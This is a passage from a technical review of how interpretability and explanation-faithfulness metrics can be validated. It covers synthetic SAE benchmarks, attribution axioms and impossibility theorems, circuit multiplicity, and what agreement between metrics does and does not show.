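The variants also weaken the case against TPP. When Chanin included the oracle and the damaged SAEs, TPP's correlation was +0.18 on the standard model but between +0.65 and +0.77 on the variants. This comparison favors TPP, since four of the nine SAEs in each variant were perfect or broken and should have been easy to rank. Even so, a result near zero on one synthetic model does not reliably show how TPP performs in general.

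Two of the scores that Chanin recommends reporting, automated interpretation and RAVEL, can't be tested this way on any variant. Synthetic features have no meaning in language for automated interpretation to describe, and there is no language model whose answers RAVEL could change. Both scores were consistent across repeat runs and improved with training, but neither has been tested on ranking SAEs of known quality. They are also two of the benchmarks on which SAEs with random parts nearly matched trained ones.

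### Whether features are directions

SynthSAEBench builds each activation by adding up fixed directions, as an SAE's decoder does, so the synthetic model has the structure that SAEs are designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this and present the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails even when its main assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real model. We can conclude less when a metric passes, because its success may depend on that assumption.

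Real models seem to violate the assumption for at least some concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, colors and temperatures along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve. The SAEs they studied broke these shapes into fragments.

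This would be a problem for the ground-truth scores themselves. For example, the seven days of the week might be arranged in a circle. One SAE might represent the circle with a few directions that span its plane, and another with a separate detector for each day. Both could reconstruct the activations well, and neither would be the only correct answer. But a score such as MCC is computed against a single list of true directions, so it would count at least one of them as wrong.

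Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer evidence on the other side. They prove that if activations are sums of a few directions at a time, then under suitable conditions small SAEs should find the most common features and larger SAEs should keep them. In two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. This fits the theory well, but stable features could have other causes, including biases that all SAEs share. The two findings are also compatible, since a model might represent some concepts as directions and others as curves.

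Results from SynthSAEBench have carried over to language models with mixed success. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin describes letting Claude, Anthropic's language model, work on improving SAEs on the benchmark with occasional guidance. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, but its new encoder "seems to break" on language models at the setting that had worked best. Chanin suspects that Claude had tuned the design too closely to one synthetic model, but SAEBench was too noisy to confirm or rule this out. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces a method that leads on SynthSAEBench and on RAVEL with Gemma-2-2B, where its largest SAE scored 0.827 against 0.748 for the best comparable design. Both cases run into the regress again, because judging whether a synthetic result holds on a language model requires a metric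 that is already trusted there.

### Board games and supervised dictionaries

Karvonen and colleagues (2024) had earlier sought a compromise between synthetic activations and ordinary language models by using transformers trained on records of chess and Othello games. The rules determine where every piece is after each move, so researchers can check whether any SAE feature identifies a given fact about the board. Shi and colleagues report that the best chess SAEs scored 0.48 on this measure, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights and 0.98 for probes.

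The chess and Othello models also revealed a fault in using preserved model predictions as a proxy score. One SAE design preserved predictions better, while another matched or beat it at representing the board. Because the activations come from a trained network, researchers don't have to assume how the features are arranged. But the list of board facts is incomplete, and an SAE gets no credit for finding a real feature that isn't on it, such as a strategic idea. Some facts are also too easy to guess. In an early layer where probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 at reconstructing it, but only 0.01 once the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares.

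Makelov and colleagues took a similar approach to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They knew which names each prompt contained and in what order, so they could use these labels to compute a supervised dictionary of directions as a reference for SAEs. They then tested whether editing a few SAE features had the same effect as swapping in an activation from a prompt with different names. SAEs with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones, a difference that RAVEL had missed. However, the test still measures control over the output, so an SAE could pass with features that don't match the labeled ones.

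## Choosing a metric by formal requirements

Every test so far has needed a reference explanation, and the result has depended on how researchers defined or built it. Another approach is to list properties that any acceptable explanation must have and check for those instead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) took this approach in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because they could think of no experiment that separated the possible causes of a bad result. If deleting an attribution's top pixels hardly changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, the network may be behaving oddly, or the damaged image may be unlike anything in the training data. A proof, however, can show that a method has a required property. Such requirements can also expose a faulty metric, because a metric is faulty if it prefers attributions that lack a property every faithful attribution has.

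### Axioms for attributions

Let F be the function a network computes, x the input and x′ a baseline, which is a reference input such as a black image that stands for the absence of information. An attribution gives feature i the number aᵢ. The main axioms are:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output, so a₁ + ... + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity to relevant inputs: if x and x′ differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature's attribution isn't zero.
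- Dummy: a feature that never affects F gets zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes F, and the two have equal values in x and equal values in x′, they get equal attributions.
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

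Several of these axioms are older than deep learning. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the players in a cooperative game should divide what they earn together, and proved that only one division satisfies versions of completeness, dummy, symmetry and linearity. Each player gets the average increase in earnings when they join, taken over all the orders in which the players could arrive. SHAP, a popular attribution method, treats features as the players. Shapley's axioms therefore have support that doesn't depend on any attribution method, but that support comes from the problem of fair division, and an explanation doesn't need to treat features such as pixels fairly.

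Sundararajan and colleagues used sensitivity to reject plain gradients. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so the only input gets zero attribution, even though changing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. They used implementation invariance to reject DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which compute attributions backward through the network one layer at a time and can give different answers for networks that compute the same function.

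Implementation invariance suits attributions much better than circuits. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, explain that this axiom makes attributions ignore all of a model's internal workings. But a circuit is a claim about those internal workings. If two networks compute the same function with different components, a circuit that is true of one is false of the other, and a metric that obeyed the axiom couldn't distinguish the two networks.

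### Two answers that satisfy the axioms

Even for attributions, the axioms can leave the answer open. Take f = x₁x₂² at the input (1,1), with (0,0) as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1, so the attributions must add up to 1. The Shapley value considers both orders in which the features could change:

1. If x₁ changes first, f stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when x₂ changes. x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.
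2. If x₂ changes first, f stays at 0 and then rises to 1 when x₁ changes. x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

The average is (1/2, 1/2). Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, instead moves both features together in a straight line from baseline to input and adds up the gradients on the way. At a fraction t of the distance, both features equal t, so

a₁ = ∫₀¹ x₂² dt = ∫₀¹ t² dt = 1/3

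a₂ = ∫₀¹ 2x₁x₂ dt = ∫₀¹ 2t² dt = 2/3

The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. They also satisfy symmetry, but it doesn't apply here because swapping x₁ and x₂ changes f = x₁x₂². Their results differ because the Shapley value uses f only where each feature is 0 or 1, and at those points x₁x₂² equals x₁x₂. Integrated gradients also depends on the values in between, where the exponent changes f.

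More axioms could break the tie in favor of either method. Suppose x₂ is the width of a square tile, and someone records its area instead. The function becomes x₁ times the area, and integrated gradients now gives (1/2, 1/2), although the output for every tile is the same as before. The Shapley value doesn't change, which counts in its favor. Now suppose a courier charges a dollar for each kilogram above three, and two people put 1 kg and 3 kg of the same rice in one parcel. Integrated gradients divides the one-dollar charge by weight, into 25 and 75 cents. The Shapley value divides it into 50 cents each, which seems wrong when the rice is all the same. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value splits it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective."

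Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, integrated gradients is provably the only one that preserves symmetry. The Shapley value averages over several paths, so this uniqueness proof doesn't exclude it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reach integrated gradients from other sets of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these results, points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The requirements therefore fit a preferred method. The restriction that makes the method unique has much less justification than the individual axioms.

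The choice of baseline adds further freedom. The table gives the attributions to x₁ and x₂ for the same function at the same input.

| Baseline | Change in f | Shapley value | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| (2,2) | −7 | −2.50, −4.50 | −2.33, −4.67 |

All eight attributions are complete, so we can't use completeness to tell which baseline is right. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the feature's distance from its baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero. Painting a black pixel black likewise had no effect in the decision-tree test.

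### What complete and linear attributions can't tell

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what someone can learn about a model from an attribution that satisfies the axioms. Three models with one input each show the idea. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0:

- Model A is f(x) = x.
- Model B rises steeply as 4x until x = 0.5, then falls as 3 − 2x.
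- Model C is 1 − x until x = 0.5, then x.

With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). Models A and B both get an attribution of 1, but near x = 1, A's output rises with x and B's falls. Someone who wants a higher output therefore can't tell from the attribution whether to increase or decrease x. Model C behaves exactly like A near x = 1 but gets an attribution of 0.

The theorem generalizes this. It covers any complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, on two conditions. First, the baseline must include values outside the neighborhood of x that the user cares about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough to behave in any of the relevant ways near x and follow simple bent lines elsewhere, as neural networks can. Take any two ways that the output might depend on a feature near x, and any rule that uses the attribution to decide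 between them. Let p be the rule's probability of being right on the worst-case model of the first type, and q the same for the second type. Then

p + q ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves p + q = 1, so in the worst case a user can't learn from these attributions whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, an inference that the theorem doesn't allow.

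A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also tested ordinarily trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. To measure how a network depended on a feature, they varied that feature by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every experiment. Gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less damaging than they seem, because each feature was a single pixel, which usually has a tiny effect on the output.

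Some questions about a model can still be answered despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient reliably shows whether the output will respond. A user can also run the model repeatedly instead of using attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether it responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and over 90 percent of real effects detected.

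These results weaken the case for using the axioms as a filter. Sensitivity excludes gradients, but for very small changes the gradient is right and the methods that satisfy the axioms may be wrong. Completeness requires an attribution to account for the difference between the input and a baseline that may be far away. That comparison is reasonable, but someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know what would happen if their income were slightly higher.

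Other impossibility results have different causes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate scores for each feature can't describe some very simple functions of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. The OR function posed a similar problem, because no set of inputs could express that either one was enough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no single ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete for all equally good models, because those models can rely on different features. This doesn't rule out a faithful ranking for one of the models.

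### Requirements on the evaluation

Axioms can also apply to the metric itself. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose three principles. A metric shouldn't always prefer the same explanation when the input changes, or when the model changes. Its scores also shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They compared eight existing metrics with their own, AXE, and found that only AXE satisfied all three.

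AXE measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output on their own. It finds the most similar cases in the dataset, comparing only those features, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the case being explained. Suppose a model returns 1 whenever the first of two features is positive, and the data form a cluster in each quadrant. An explanation that picks the first feature scores about 1, while one that picks the second scores about 0.5 because cases with similar values for the second feature are split between both predictions.

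Rawal and colleagues have a good argument for the third principle. Many metrics measure how well an explanation predicts the change in output when the input is altered slightly. Each such metric has, by definition, an explanation that scores best. For one common way of altering inputs, LIME produces that explanation, so it scores well because it shares the metric's assumptions.

But the principle conflicts with faithfulness. Suppose a dataset records everyone's height in both centimeters and inches, and two models are identical except that one uses only the centimeters and the other only the inches. Their outputs differ only when the two heights don't match, which can't happen for a real person. A metric that ignores unrealistic inputs must therefore give the explanation "height in centimeters" the same score for both models, although it is true of only one. AXE would also score the two columns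 equally for either model, which violates the spirit of the dummy axiom. The difference doesn't matter for predicting how the models treat real people, so the third principle fits a metric of usefulness better than a metric of faithfulness.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models that decide by race or sex but behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP attributes their decisions to the wrong feature. AXE scored the true explanation above the false ones in all ten cases, while two metrics that perturb inputs failed in three and seven cases. However, the deception targets methods that perturb inputs, and the protected feature was easy for AXE to find because it alone decided the outcome on real data. The result is a good reason not to rely on perturbation when someone may have tampered with the model, but it is only weak evidence of how well AXE works on ordinary models.

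*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) openly fits its requirements to a method by setting two conditions that a training procedure can be designed to satisfy. An attribution must predict the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if those interventions mask words, the model's training data must have included masked text. Gradient methods fail the first condition, and perturbation methods fail the second on ordinary models. These conditions favor models trained to pass, but both have independent support. For example, the FunnyBirds networks were trained on images of birds with missing parts for the same reason that the second condition requires masked text.

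In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) aim to replace the many task-specific tests with one criterion. Their Generalised Explanation Faithfulness measures whether distortions of the explanation align with distortions of the model, taking into account the curved geometry of both. They applied it to local linear methods, explanations written by language models, and SAEs, among others. The underlying requirement applies to any method, since an explanation that stays the same when the model changes can hardly be describing the model. But it is only a necessary condition. A method that always swapped the scores of the first two words would produce changes of the same size as a correct method, so a criterion that compared only sizes would rate the two equally.

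### Axioms for mechanistic interpretations

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, took their axioms from abstract interpretation, a technique that computer scientists use to analyze programs by approximating what they do. They treat an explanation as a readable program with one step for each part of the network. One function translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back. Each axiom must hold on all but a fraction ε of inputs:

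- Prefix equivalence: running the program up to any step gives the same symbols as running the network to that point and translating.
- Component equivalence: each step of the program, starting from the network's own translated state, gives the right next state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the program replaces the network up to any step and the network finishes the job, the output doesn't change.
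- Component replaceability: the same holds when the program replaces only one part.

The axioms about prefixes matter because errors can build up. If ten steps are each wrong on 2 percent of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 20 percent.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula with five variables can be true. They concluded that its first block reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in the second block respond to particular assignments of true and false to the variables. Their simpler description of these neurons lists the assignments that activate each one, and their other description uses decision trees, which can also include assignments that suppress it. The error rates are upper 95 percent confidence limits.

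| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the neurons' state | Changes the output when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simpler description preserves the output better but describes the neurons much less accurately. A metric based only on the output would therefore give a higher score to the less accurate account of the mechanism. This is a strong argument for checking internal states, regardless of how the explanation was found. It also means that which of two explanations is better can depend on the axiom used to compare them.

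Analysts can choose how to translate between activations and symbols, much as they can choose a baseline. Palumbo and colleagues also checked a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. When they treated internal states as equal if they had the same later effects, ε was about 0.0003, which means there were no violations in the test. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, ε for the second component was 1. The first choice removes differences that have no effect on the answer, but it makes the test of internal states closer to another test of outputs. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

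### When many explanations pass

These proposals all aim to narrow the set of acceptable explanations, but more than one may always remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that gave perfect answers when run without the rest of the network. On average, a circuit's activations fit about 536 different readings of its neurons as logic gates.

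They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and swapping signals between inputs to find neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

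The circuit counts exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. It is more worrying that a network can pass every swapping test for two different algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter rules, such as accounting for all of the network's states and justifying whatever an explanation leaves out. InterpBench's strictness loss imposes a similar requirement during training. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, so language models, which do many things at once, may be less ambiguous. But in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

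In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two groups that published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. They propose choosing between explanations by virtues that philosophers of science have defended, such as simplicity and success on new data. An advantage of these virtues is that nobody devised them to favor an interpretability method. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently, and Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

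*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much explanations vary under normal research practice. The study used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search method, ablation, metric and size threshold. Every option came from published work. A fixed program turned the resulting circuits into statements a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, for example that the behavior depends mainly on a few components in late layers. Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. The table shows how often pairs of these statements disagreed.

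| Comparison | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size, compared only on early, middle or late layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, compared in the same way | 38.2% |

The two most common statements located the behavior in early layers (41 percent) and in late layers (28 percent). The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their connections, partly because the circuits differed so much in size. A third of them had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000, and a circuit with 10 connections can share at most 0.1 percent with one that has 10,000.

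Mahale's study is weaker evidence than Méloux and colleagues' that many true explanations exist. Méloux and colleagues' circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, while accuracy in Mahale's study ranged from 51 percent for one circuit size to 95 percent for another, so many of the conflicting statements may be wrong. Mahale's results do show that an analyst's choices strongly affect the published explanation, at least for one small model and one task. Holding the metric constant removes less than a fifth of the disagreement.

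### Fit to a stated claim

A metric can be valid even if no unique explanation exists, as long as the explanation makes a definite claim. For OR at (1,1), sufficiency correctly gives {x₁} and {x₂} the same perfect score, since either input alone is enough to make the output 1. A metric that gives all 85 XOR circuits a perfect score is correct if the claim is that each circuit can produce the answers alone, but not if the claim is that the network normally relies only on that circuit.

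*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) develops this reply for attributions and selected words. It describes a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favor, and how to combine the results. It proves that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the others' rankings. It argues that the general idea of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so metrics can disagree without any being defective. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that researchers making claims about a model's internals state the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions that define it, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. For example,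 an experiment may show that changing certain activations makes a model refuse more often on the tested prompts. This can be true of several layers at once, and it doesn't show that any of them is the refusal mechanism.

Ordinary statistics can partly validate a claim stated this precisely. Palumbo and colleagues' ε is a proportion of inputs, so they could put a confidence limit on it without knowing the true explanation. The choice of ablation is part of the claim, so researchers must report any change to it.

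This risks returning to Bridgman's position, where faithfulness means whatever the test measures. A claim avoids this only if it also predicts the results of interventions not used to score it, because those results could show it to be false. Someone also has to show that the claim is the one users need. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices in which American lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit. One bank has proposed choosing the reasons with a version of the Shapley value. The purpose of the notices supports some parts of this procedure but leaves others unresolved. An applicant might get different reasons if the lender used integrated gradients or a different baseline, and the axioms don't determine which list the law requires.

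## Relying on agreement between metrics

When no axiom singles out a metric, a researcher can compute several and trust the results on which they agree. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) checked whether different faithfulness metrics gave similar rankings of 13 attribution methods on models that read forms, receipts and other documents. They reasoned that agreement can raise confidence in an evaluation.

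If two unrelated metrics both score explanation A above explanation B, A is probably more faithful, just as a story is probably true if two witnesses who have never met both tell it. The probability depends on how often both metrics are wrong at once.

### What a shared verdict is worth

Suppose two metrics each pick the more faithful of two explanations 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. They therefore agree in 68 percent of cases, and when they agree, they are right 0.64/0.68 = 94 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, the second metric adds nothing. The middle row assumes that they give identical verdicts in half of the cases and err independently in the rest.

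| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Agree | Shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Shared in half the cases | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

The metrics agree most often in the last row, where their agreement is worth least.

On a real model, nobody knows either the 80 percent or the degree of independence. A researcher sees only how often the metrics agree, and the same rate of agreement fits very different situations:

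| Accuracy of each metric | Cases with shared errors | Agree | Shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | None | 84% | 99% |
| 80% | Half | 84% | 86% |
| 60% | Two thirds | 84% | 62% |

Telling these rows apart requires cases where the right answer is known, so the regress returns. Adding a third metric helps only if its errors are also independent. The three pairwise rates of agreement then determine all three accuracies, provided that each metric is right more than half the time. But if the metrics share their errors in half the cases, the same calculation gives 91 percent for metrics that are 80 percent accurate.

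Agreement between two metrics can make their verdict less likely to be correct. In Zaman and Srivastava's FactCheck task on Gemma, early answering identified the faithful explanation 42 percent of the time and filler tokens 28 percent. If the two metrics' errors were independent, the explanation they both scored higher would be faithful only 22 percent of the time. Someone without labels showing which explanation was faithful would have taken the agreement as confirmation.

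### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have long had to test measures of traits such as honesty without knowing people's true levels. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished two kinds of agreement. Agreement between very similar procedures, such as the same questionnaire given twice, shows that a measure is reliable. Agreement between very different procedures, which they called convergent validity, is evidence that the measure is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. The difference between reliability and validity is a matter of degree, because procedures can be more or less independent. Regnault's comparison of air thermometers with one another was closer to a test of reliability.

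They added a second requirement, discriminant validity, which means that a measure shouldn't correlate too highly with measures of other things. This matters because scores partly reflect the method used to obtain them. In data from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The ratings evidently reflected a general impression of each child much more than anything the test measured. A researcher who compared only one set of peer ratings with another could have found excellent agreement and missed this.

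By this standard, some reported agreement between faithfulness metrics shows only reliability. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), a study of chains of thought in different languages, finds that two of its scores rank outputs almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 1.00. One score measures the change in a probability after an intervention, and the other measures the change in that probability's logarithm after the same intervention. Their agreement is a good reason to think that the results don't depend on which score one uses, which is what the comparison was meant to check, but it is hardly any evidence that either score measures faithfulness.

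A discriminant test for attributions would also measure properties that could raise a faithfulness score without the attribution being more faithful. Examples are how concentrated the attribution is on a few features and how easily the model's confidence falls on a given input, regardless of which features are deleted. Two faithfulness metrics should agree with each other more than either agrees with these measurements.

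### Shared operations

The errors of faithfulness metrics are probably not independent. Shanklin and colleagues analyzed eight well-known metrics, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. All eight alter either the features an explanation picks out or the remaining ones, and most then score the change in the model's output. These alterations can create unnatural inputs, which can mislead several metrics in the same way.

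In *DocXEval*, five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another. All five replace parts of the document with neutral values, which can produce unnatural inputs. Saifullah and colleagues recognize this and tested different replacement values to reduce the problem, but any unnaturalness that remains can still affect all five metrics at once.

Occlusion, which replaces parts of the input and records how the output changes, came out as the most faithful method overall. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some metrics resemble an explanation method so closely that they mainly measure similarity to it. Occlusion may well be the best of the 13 methods, but the five metrics work much as it does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent metrics would be.

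Saifullah and colleagues also judged infidelity unreliable, partly because it didn't correlate with the other faithfulness metrics. Their better reason was that it barely distinguished between the methods. But *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that infidelity's rankings had an average correlation of 0.433 with those of the new metric it introduces. The average for faithfulness correlation, one of the five metrics that agreed in *DocXEval*, was only slightly higher at 0.452. Whether a metric looks like an outlier therefore depends on its settings and on which other metrics are in the comparison.

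The same problem arises when researchers check one explanation method against another. A catalog of evaluation techniques from the German research center DFKI lists seven studies that treat high agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable. Others use SHAP or Occlusion as a substitute for the true explanation. Kumar and colleagues (2020), cited in the catalog, warn that such checks may spread biases the methods share. *Order in the Court* (2021) calls the practice "agreement as evaluation" and advises researchers to stop, because without ground truth a rank correlation shows only that two rankings are similar. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also argues against judging attention-based explanations by their correlation with other methods, which barely correlate with one another.

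### Early studies on images and tables

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) borrowed reliability tests from psychology because they had no true attributions to test validity against. They reasoned that a metric must be reliable to be valid, though reliability alone isn't enough. They used one network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, four attribution methods, and an edge detector that traces outlines in the image and ignores the network.

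Two of their metrics delete pixels one by one and average the fall in the network's confidence. One deletes the most relevant pixels first, so a large fall is good, and the other deletes the least relevant first, so a small fall is good. These metrics gave nearly opposite rankings. When average color replaced the deleted pixels, the gradient-times-input method came first on one metric and last on the other. The edge detector, which uses no information about the network, was among the best when the least relevant pixels were deleted first. It scored well because it assigns low relevance to large patches of uniform color, and painting over those removes little information.

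For SHAP's attributions, the two deletion scores had a correlation of +0.77 across images. Since a high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, SHAP tended to do well by one metric on the same images where it did badly by the other. A likely explanation is that the network's confidence falls easily on some images, whichever pixels are deleted. Both scores would then partly measure this fragility, just as the peer ratings partly measured a general impression of the child.

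Replacing pixels with random colors instead of the average color also changed the first metric's scores. The correlation between the two versions' scores was only 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the attribution method. Tomsett and colleagues present these findings as an illustration from a single network, not as a general result.

Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three metrics on five datasets of tabular records:

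- Prediction gap changes the top-ranked features and measures how much the prediction moves.
- Ablation changes features in order of rank and measures how quickly the model's performance declines.
- Bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of a method's explanations with those of the other methods, and gives the best score to the method closest to the rest.

The rankings showed little agreement. Even the first two metrics, which both work by changing features, disagreed. Metrics that share an operation can make the same errors, but they don't necessarily agree.

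Barr and colleagues also ran a control on a simple model whose true attributions were known. They assigned a growing share of these attributions to the wrong inputs, which made the explanations steadily less faithful. Only the ablation score worsened steadily. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half of the attributions were in the wrong place, and prediction gap moved up and down. A majority vote among the three metrics could therefore have overruled the only one that tracked the loss of faithfulness.

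Bottleneck distance itself measures agreement among candidate explanations. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the candidates are poor, the one closest to the rest will probably be poor too.

### Training on one metric and measuring the others

Metrics can correlate on a fixed set of explanations because of a shared factor such as fragility. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more active test, FaithMATE. They trained models to score higher on one metric and checked whether their scores on others rose too.

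The experiment used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic). Four of its six metrics alter the text of the reasoning: early answering, filler tokens, adding mistakes and paraphrasing. The fifth, CC-SHAP, was measured but not used for training because it is slow. The sixth, called parametric, alters the weights so that the model unlearns the knowledge behind one reasoning step at a time, and counts how often the answer changes.

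For each question, a model wrote 40 chains of thought, and the researchers used the chosen metric to pick the most and least faithful. They then trained the model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one.

| Trained on | Measured on | Cases with a gain |
|---|---|---|
| One text-altering metric | The other three, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One text-altering metric | The other three, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
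| One text-altering metric | Parametric, both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Parametric | Text-altering metrics and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Parametric | Text-altering metrics and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

If training moved the other scores at random, about half of them would rise, so the shares that rose among the text-altering metrics, 63 and 71 percent, are only modestly above chance. Gains were more consistent between these metrics and the parametric one, which is encouraging by Campbell and Fiske's standard because altering text and altering weights are very different operations.

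The counts include gains as small as 0.0005. The last row leaves out one combination of model and training method for which four of the five scores fell. Including it makes the count 24 of 30, the same as on OpenBookQA.

Training may also have raised several scores by making the models more confident rather than more faithful. The text-altering metrics measure how far the probability of the answer falls, and that probability can fall further if it starts higher. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every case, so confidence may have risen too. But higher confidence can't easily explain the parametric gains, since a confident model's answers should be harder to change. Gains also carried over on LogiQA, even though accuracy there didn't improve much on average. Comparing these models with ones trained on randomly chosen chains would help separate the two explanations.

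One pair of metrics moved in opposite directions. Training on the adding-mistakes metric lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all 6 on OpenBookQA. A model scores well on adding mistakes if its answer changes when its reasoning changes, and on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when only the wording changes. A model that becomes more sensitive to its written reasoning could therefore improve on the first and get worse on the second, even if neither metric is faulty. Sun and colleagues state that they measured agreement between the metrics, not their validity.

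### What disagreement proves

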